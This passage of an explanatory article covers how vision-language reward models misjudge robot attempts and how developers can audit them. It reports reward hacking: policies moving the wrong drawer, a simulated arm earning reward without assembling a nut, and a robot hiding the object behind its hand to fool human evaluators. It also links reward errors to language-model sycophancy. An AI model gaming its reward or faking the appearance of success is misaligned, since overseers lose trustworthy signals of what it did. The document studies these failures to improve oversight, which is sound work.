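The repair removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the software re-renders the frames with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. Robometer then scores the altered frames, in which the upper drawer hasn't moved. This removed nearly all the increase in wrong-object failures on the drawer task. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, it eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

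Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back didn't help. A simpler rule that cancelled the reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm didn't help either. The starting policy succeeded 88 times, but in 85 of those it also moved another drawer that far, and training with this rule cut the number of successes to 25.

Re-rendering needs a simulator, and it can hide damage the robot causes. If the arm knocks over a vase that the instruction doesn't mention, the software shows the vase upright in the frames it gives Robometer, so the reward can't discourage the robot from breaking things on its way to the drawer.

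### False successes and false failures

Lee and colleagues collected simpler mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model with extra training for robotics. The model scored real attempts from 1 to 5, and the researchers separately asked it to describe each video in detail:

- The gripper missed a drawer's handle and dropped to one side, leaving the drawer closed. The model gave the attempt 5. In its description, the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled.
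- The robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave it only 2. The description ended with the gripper in front of the handle, about to grasp it.
- The robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down. The model gave this 5 and described the robot placing the toy on the cloth.

The model described the objects and setting correctly, including the label on a can of green beans. Lee and colleagues suggest that it fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. This explanation fits the two false successes, but the descriptions came from a separate prompt, so they may not reflect how the model chose its scores. The three cases were hand-picked and can't show how common each mistake is.

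False successes usually harm training more than missed successes do. Suppose an early policy succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts. A reward that misses half the successes reinforces only two or three attempts, all of them successful, so the policy still learns the right behaviour, but more slowly. A reward that catches every success but also accepts 10% of the failures reinforces 14 or 15 attempts, about two thirds of them failures.

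In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained an arm to reach a target position while randomly turning some positive rewards negative, or some negative rewards positive. The arm still learned when the reward missed a very large share of successes, but performance dropped sharply as false successes increased. However, if a reward misses every success, or every success of a particular kind, training gives the policy no signal to repeat them.

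Older vision-language rewards were often high for failed attempts. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards that measure how closely a model's numerical representation of a video matches its representation of the instruction. The rewards stayed high when the researchers reversed a video or showed only the first half of a two-part task. In navigation tasks and games, agents trained with these rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

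Whether training amplifies an error may also depend on how widely the error applies. Some studies of language models trained on automatically checked answers report that training tolerates checker error rates of up to 20%, while others find that it amplifies the errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Reward hacking increased as the checker's false positives became more universal across prompts, and the effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. By this account, a robot reward that overrates the same failure in every scene would be prone to reward hacking.

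Average accuracy is still useful. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained with it. But an average gives little weight to an error that is rare in the test videos, even if a policy can easily exploit it.

### The nut that was never assembled

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example of reward hacking. It used Qwen3-VL, with no extra robot training, to judge whether a simulated arm had assembled a nut. The model's reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs. The model often labeled an attempt a success when the arm had only picked up the nut.

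Their repair, Demo2Reward, leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its instruction with the help of a few demonstrations. In simulation it used three:

1. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that all begin at the start and end at successive frames. Labels in the demonstration data show which clips end in success.
2. The model judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. A second model sees some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction.
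4. The software keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the process for 100 steps.

The score is the share of unfinished clips judged correctly, plus 0.01 times the share of successful clips judged correctly. Avoiding false successes therefore counts a hundred times as much as recognising real ones. An instruction that makes the model reject every clip scores almost perfectly, so the researchers run the search ten times and keep the best result.

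When the task was to pick up a can and put it in the right place, the rewritten instruction cut false successes from 26.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of real successes that the model recognised from 100% to 68.8%. These figures come from the clips used to choose the instruction, so the error rate on new attempts could be higher.

Demo2Reward still raised success rates by up to 40% on four simulated tasks. On one of them, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it came close to training with the true reward. For a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward used ten demonstrations to rewrite the instruction. The trained policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-defined test of success, and after about 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

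Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the new instruction may fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if the camera or lighting changes. The demonstrations also leave out many kinds of failure. Every negative clip shows the beginning of a correct attempt, so none shows a robot putting the wrong object in the right place. These clips can teach the model to wait until the task is finished, but they give little direct protection against the error in the drawer experiment.

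A simpler way to reduce false successes is to set a higher confidence threshold. *VLAW* (2026) accepts an attempt only if its fine-tuned judge assigns a probability above 0.8 to the answer "yes". This threshold substantially reduced false successes on 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand.

### The same video in different words

Demo2Reward works because a new instruction can change a model's evaluation of the same video. This sensitivity is a problem for a user who types in a request without knowing that different phrasing would have produced a different reward.

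In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording an instruction changes the reward, using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure or the way the instruction expressed the action and its goal, but kept the meaning. Many models gave the same recording substantially different progress scores, and some changed their verdict from failure to success. The changes were larger when the new wording was further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce them. Reward models trained on robot attempts were considerably more stable.

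When a training run uses one fixed instruction, this sensitivity causes a systematic error that more attempts won't average out. If the robot learns from many differently worded instructions, the same movement may earn a high reward under one and a low reward under another.

*reWordBench* (2025) found the same weakness in reward models for text, where small changes in wording can alter scores and reverse preferences. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the resulting loss of accuracy on one difficult set of questions. A similar approach might work for robot rewards, but consistent scores can still be wrong. Robometer could learn to give ten phrasings of "open the middle drawer" the same score without accounting for the word "middle" in any of them.

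### Which errors will better models fix?

Some errors are perceptual. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a closed drawer full marks, a mistake anyone can see in the video. Better models should make fewer errors like this. The newest general models already rank attempts in unfamiliar scenes better than Robometer does, but they still can't recover something the camera didn't record.

A model can understand the scene and the goal and still get the numbers in the reward wrong. The drawer reward had the right terms, but its weights gave more reward for holding the handle than for opening the drawer. Stronger models write better first drafts, but the right weights also depend on the robot, so a system that can run experiments has an advantage over one that only reasons about the task.

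A reward model can misinterpret a task because it misapplies a clear instruction or because the instruction is ambiguous. Robometer made the first kind of error with an instruction to open the middle drawer. Better models should reduce this error, and there is some evidence that they do. When a newer general model judged a robot that kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of fruit, training corrected the behaviour completely. The CriticHack experiments used reward models with only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how often the strongest models make wrong-object errors. An instruction to lie down, however, is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which way up the robot should be. A better model may guess correctly more often or notice that it should ask, but it can't find the answer in the instruction.

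Unstated wishes are even harder to account for. Suppose a robot opens the correct drawer quickly but bangs it against its stop. The owner may be annoyed because a baby is asleep next door, even if the reward model's perception, weights and interpretation of the instruction were all sound. A model can learn that most people dislike banging, but it can't infer what this owner prefers tonight without some evidence from the owner or the situation.

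Real failures don't always fit one category. A high score for a slammed drawer could mean that the model failed to detect the slam, gave it too little weight or had no information that slamming mattered. A developer can narrow this down by asking the model to describe what happened before asking it for a score. If the description includes the slam and the score is still high, the problem is in the scoring, and a better camera won't fix it.

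### Rewards learned from people fail too

Human labels can also reward the appearance of success. In a 2017 post about its work on human preferences, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to the human evaluators as if it were grasping it.

Luo and colleagues connect their results to earlier research on language models and image generators, in which optimising a learned reward for too long made the outputs worse by an independent measure. They also note that the rule they used for the drawer explains how training on human feedback makes language models more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. If agreeable answers earn above-average rewards, training makes them more common, even when they are wrong.

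People also make mistakes about robots, like the ICPL volunteer who misjudged which humanoid was fastest. Even accurate labels can mislead a reward model, as happened with the red cubes.

People are clearly better at correcting the wrong-drawer failure, though. Someone comparing new clips throughout training would soon see the arm opening the upper drawer and could mark those clips as worse. A fixed reward model like Robometer never gets that correction. Having a model label new clips during training helps only if it can tell the drawers apart; otherwise it will repeat the mistake in every round.

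## What does a person still have to check, and how much work is it?

Using a model saves no labeling work if a person still labels every comparison. One compromise is to have a person label only the comparisons where the model's confidence is low and let the model label the rest. This misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, so a person also needs to check a random sample of the model's labels.

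### Sending the doubtful comparisons to a person

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes PrefVLM, a method that gets its first labels from LIV, a small model that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers. PrefVLM scores each frame of a clip by how closely its numbers match those of the instruction, then labels the clip with the higher total as the better one. These labels are easy to produce but poor in quality, and robots trained on them alone had little success.

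PrefVLM therefore trains a reward network on the labels and looks for labels that the network finds improbable. Networks tend to learn consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an improbable label is more likely to be a mistake. If p is the probability that the network gives to LIV's label, the software calculates −ln p and handles the label in one of three ways:

- If the value is low, it keeps the label.
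- If the value is above 6.9, meaning that p is below 1 in 1,000, it reverses the label without asking anyone.
- If the value is in between, it treats the pair as doubtful and may send it to a person, depending on the budget.

The person's answers train the reward network and some small layers added to LIV, which should improve LIV's later labels.

On five simulated arm tasks, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE's success rates with 1,000 human labels instead of 2,000. It needed only 500 when LIV had already adapted to a related task. A follow-up, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), introduces ROVED, which uses the same test for doubt. Across eight tasks, ROVED needed about half as many labels as PEBBLE on most and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. With help from a related task, it needed as few as 2,500 labels to match a PEBBLE run that used 25,000.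 The researchers set the label budgets at the smallest number that gave PEBBLE a success rate above 50%, so matching PEBBLE doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is reliable.

Neither paper describes any human participants. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the "oracle" in one ROVED experiment, and a scripted teacher very probably supplied the other labels. A person would need 49 hours to give 25,000 labels at 7 seconds each, and the published results average five runs. The method might save less work with real people, who often can't decide between similar clips.

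### When the model is wrong but has no doubts

Suppose LIV gives a high score to any open drawer, regardless of which drawer the instruction names. The reward network learns the same rule from LIV's labels, so it assigns the wrong labels a high probability and the software keeps them. If LIV labels one of these pairs correctly, the network may assign that label such a low probability that the software reverses it.

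Ghosh and colleagues saw a similar problem when they used PrefVLM's filter without any human labels. The filter amplified LIV's errors, and the robot's success hardly improved. The full method starts with 250 human labels, but these help only if they include the kind of mistake that matters, and an untrained robot may not have made that mistake yet, such as opening the wrong drawer.

Larger models also make mistakes that a test for doubt could miss. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on whether they could tell if robots had succeeded in 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for guessing. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on fine contact. The paper also examines one model's reasoning. That model tended to judge an attempt successful when the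 evidence was unclear, and its wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning.

Asking several models isn't a reliable solution. A majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. Eleven of the models were all wrong about the same 59 attempts, so looking for disagreement among them would not have flagged those cases. The newest models weren't in the test and may do better, but a developer still needs to measure their errors on the specific task.

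This is a good reason to have people label some random pairs. In the PrefVLM experiments, having people label random pairs worked less well than having them label doubtful ones, but still better than PEBBLE with the same number of human labels.

### Auditing 100 comparisons

For a basic audit, the developer picks 100 comparisons at random, hides the model's labels and asks a person to judge each pair. Suppose the model was right on 85. The usual 95% margin of error is

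1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.07

so the model's accuracy is probably between 78% and 92%. At the 7 seconds per answer that Kadokawa and colleagues measured, the audit takes about 12 minutes. Halving the margin takes 400 comparisons, or about 47 minutes.

Some of the 15 disagreements may be the person's mistakes. In *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a collection of labelled robot failures, two people reviewing the same attempts agreed 92.5% of the time. It is worth having a second person judge some of the pairs, especially those where the first person and the model disagree.

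Software can look for some biases without a person. If it queries every pair of images in both orders, a consistent labeller will choose the second image half the time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) reports that small VLMs queried this way on four arm tasks favoured the second image in at least 80% of the labels that expressed a preference.

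A random sample may contain too few close pairs to measure the model's accuracy on them reliably. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs are close, and the model is right on 10 of those and 75 of the other 80. Its overall accuracy is 85%, but its accuracy is 50% on the close pairs and 94% on the rest. With only 20 close pairs, the margin of error on the 50% is about 22 percentage points, so the developer should add more close pairs and report accuracy on them separately.

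VLMs had more trouble with similar images in the RL-VLM-F experiments, and *PRIMT* (2025) reports the same pattern when VLM labels are compared with human experts' labels. *WAtcher* (2026), which labels short windows of robot video for hazards, found that people agreed with the automatic labels on 95.7% of 300 random windows. They agreed with GPT-6 Astra's labels on 88% of 100 ambiguous windows. Ambiguous windows made up 6.8% of the total, so a random sample of 100 would contain about seven of them.

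The audit also needs attempts by the trained policy. Training changes which pairs the model has to judge, so an audit from the first round can't justify trusting the labels in later rounds. Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy pairs and 70% of close ones. If 80% of pairs are easy at the start, its overall accuracy is 90%. Once the robot is competent and only 20% are easy, accuracy falls to 75%, although the model hasn't changed. In the ROVED experiments, success rose at first and later fell when LIV didn't learn from new feedback.

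Even a repeated audit can miss rare failures. If 100 random checks find no example of a particular error, its true rate could still be about 3%. So a person should also look at the attempts with the highest rewards, even though these are a poor guide to average accuracy.

Research on language agents suggests which other predicted rewards to check. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) found that correcting only false successes removed 72% to 90% of the error in the training signal. In another environment, false failures were more common, so it is safer to check for both. Using the pattern of predicted rewards to choose which groups of attempts to check captured nearly twice as much of the useful correction as choosing at random. The groups that changed most tended to contain both predicted successes and predicted failures. When every attempt in a group gets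 the same reward, this kind of training has no basis for favoring one attempt over another, and checking often leaves the rewards equal.

### Using a small sample to correct the model

An audit can also show whether the model accepts too many attempts or too few. Suppose it accepts 62% of 10,000 attempts as successes, and a person checks 200 of them at random. The model accepted 128 of the 200 and the person accepted 108, so the model overestimated the success rate in this sample by 10 points. Subtracting this from 62% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

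If the model and the person disagreed on 28 of the 200 attempts, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 7 using the person's 200 labels alone. Without the model, a person would have to label around 370 attempts to match the corrected estimate's precision.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to training on comparisons. One of their methods calculates

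corrected penalty = M(all) − [M(checked) − H(checked)]

Here M is the average training penalty with the model's labels and H is the average with human labels. The part in brackets estimates how much the model's bias has distorted the penalty. Simply adding 200 human labels to 10,000 model labels wouldn't do this, because the model would still supply 98% of the data.

Xia and colleagues developed the method for language models. In one test, they biased an AI judge towards longer summaries, so it agreed with trusted labels only 63% of the time. With trusted labels for 20% of the pairs, the correction raised the trained model's win rate against reference summaries from 71.8% to 74.6%. With trusted labels for every pair, the win rate was 81.6%, so the correction closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, so the test doesn't show how well the method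 works with human labels.

A robot's reward network is trained to minimise a similar penalty, so the formula could carry over if the checked pairs cover the behaviour in the training data and are weighted to match it. If close pairs make up 40% of the training data but 10% of the checked sample, each checked one should count four times. If the sample contains no close pairs, no weighting can correct the model's errors on them. Very large weights also make the correction unreliable, because it depends on only a few labels.

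The software also has to estimate these weights, because a robot video doesn't come with a probability as a language model's response does. Xia and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two sources of data apart, and a similar one might work for robot attempts.

PrefVLM's doubtful pairs can't simply serve as the checked sample, because the software chose them for being doubtful. The theory assumes that human comparisons are collected independently, and Xia and colleagues leave active selection and long-horizon reinforcement learning to future work. A robot project would need both, as well as new human labels whenever the policy started doing something new.

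### What to inspect at each stage

Labels are only one source of error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of checking robot behaviour and found that those that need fewer resources and are more readily available generally provide weaker evidence of success. It makes sense to start with these checks and save hardware trials for policies that pass them.

| What to inspect | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
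|---|---|---|
| Terms in the reward code | Wrong signs, missing terms, the wrong object | Bad weights |
| Task metric, against videos | Failures that pass, successes that fail | Qualities the reviewer can't see |
| Random and close comparisons | Wrong or biased labels | Rare failures |
| Videos of high-reward attempts | Reward hacking | Excessive force, events off camera |
| Trials on hardware | Jerky movement, overloaded motors | Rare accidents |

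Luo and colleagues proposed a test to predict which failures training will increase. For a reward model that scores video, this test should come before the first training run.

**Reward code.** People are not very good at predicting what a reward will do by reading it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions for a small grid world. They chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of the participants did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93% when they also saw how closely each reward's ranking of 12 attempts matched an expert's. (The "expert" ranking actually came from the task metric.)

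Choosing weights was even harder. In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad 20% of the time when practitioners had no agreement score, and 63% when they had one based on human comparisons. With five people in one group and six in the other, these averages are very uncertain. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

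A person reading reward code should therefore concentrate on signs, variables and missing terms, and use ranked attempts to test the weights. Xie and colleagues found that 30% of the errors in GPT-4's reward code involved syntax or mismatched data shapes, and the rest came from choosing the wrong function or attribute. A model can help check the code. In *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024), researchers reversed the sign of a collision penalty so that it rewarded collisions. A model prompted to check each term found the error, while a Eureka-style search only changed the weights. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of how often people find planted errors in robot reward code.

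**Task metric.** Simulators' own success tests can be inaccurate. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the tests in RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, with human judgements of 6,500 attempts. The tests matched the human judgements only 69% of the time. They accepted 22% of failures, including an attempt that left a mug on its side under a coffee dispenser, and rejected 37% of successes. Two people who judged a sample of 1,000 attempts agreed with each other on 95.4% of them.

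By these figures, about one in five of the attempts that passed were failures. At that rate, someone who watched 20 randomly chosen passes would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. This check takes little work, and it matters for every method that uses a metric to choose a reward or decide when to stop.

Short video clips are easier to judge consistently than long ones. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently looked for failures in generated robot videos. Their agreement was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips over 80 seconds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cutting a long attempt into stages may help, as long as the reviewer also checks the final result.

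Researchers often test a policy 20 to 30 times on a real robot, which Navasardyan and colleagues note is too few to compare policies with confidence. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its measured success rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A robot that completes 30 trials without an accident could still have an accident rate of nearly 10%, so one that could injure someone needs much more testing, as well as physical safeguards.

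For one low-risk skill, a person might reasonably spend half an hour reading code and about an hour in total on five audits of 100 comparisons each. Watching 40 attempts to test the metric and 20 high-reward attempts in each of the five rounds would take another 35 minutes, at 15 seconds per video. Thirty hardware trials at two minutes each would add an hour. The total is about three hours, compared with 29 hours to label 15,000 comparisons. Much of this three-hour workload recurs with every new skill.
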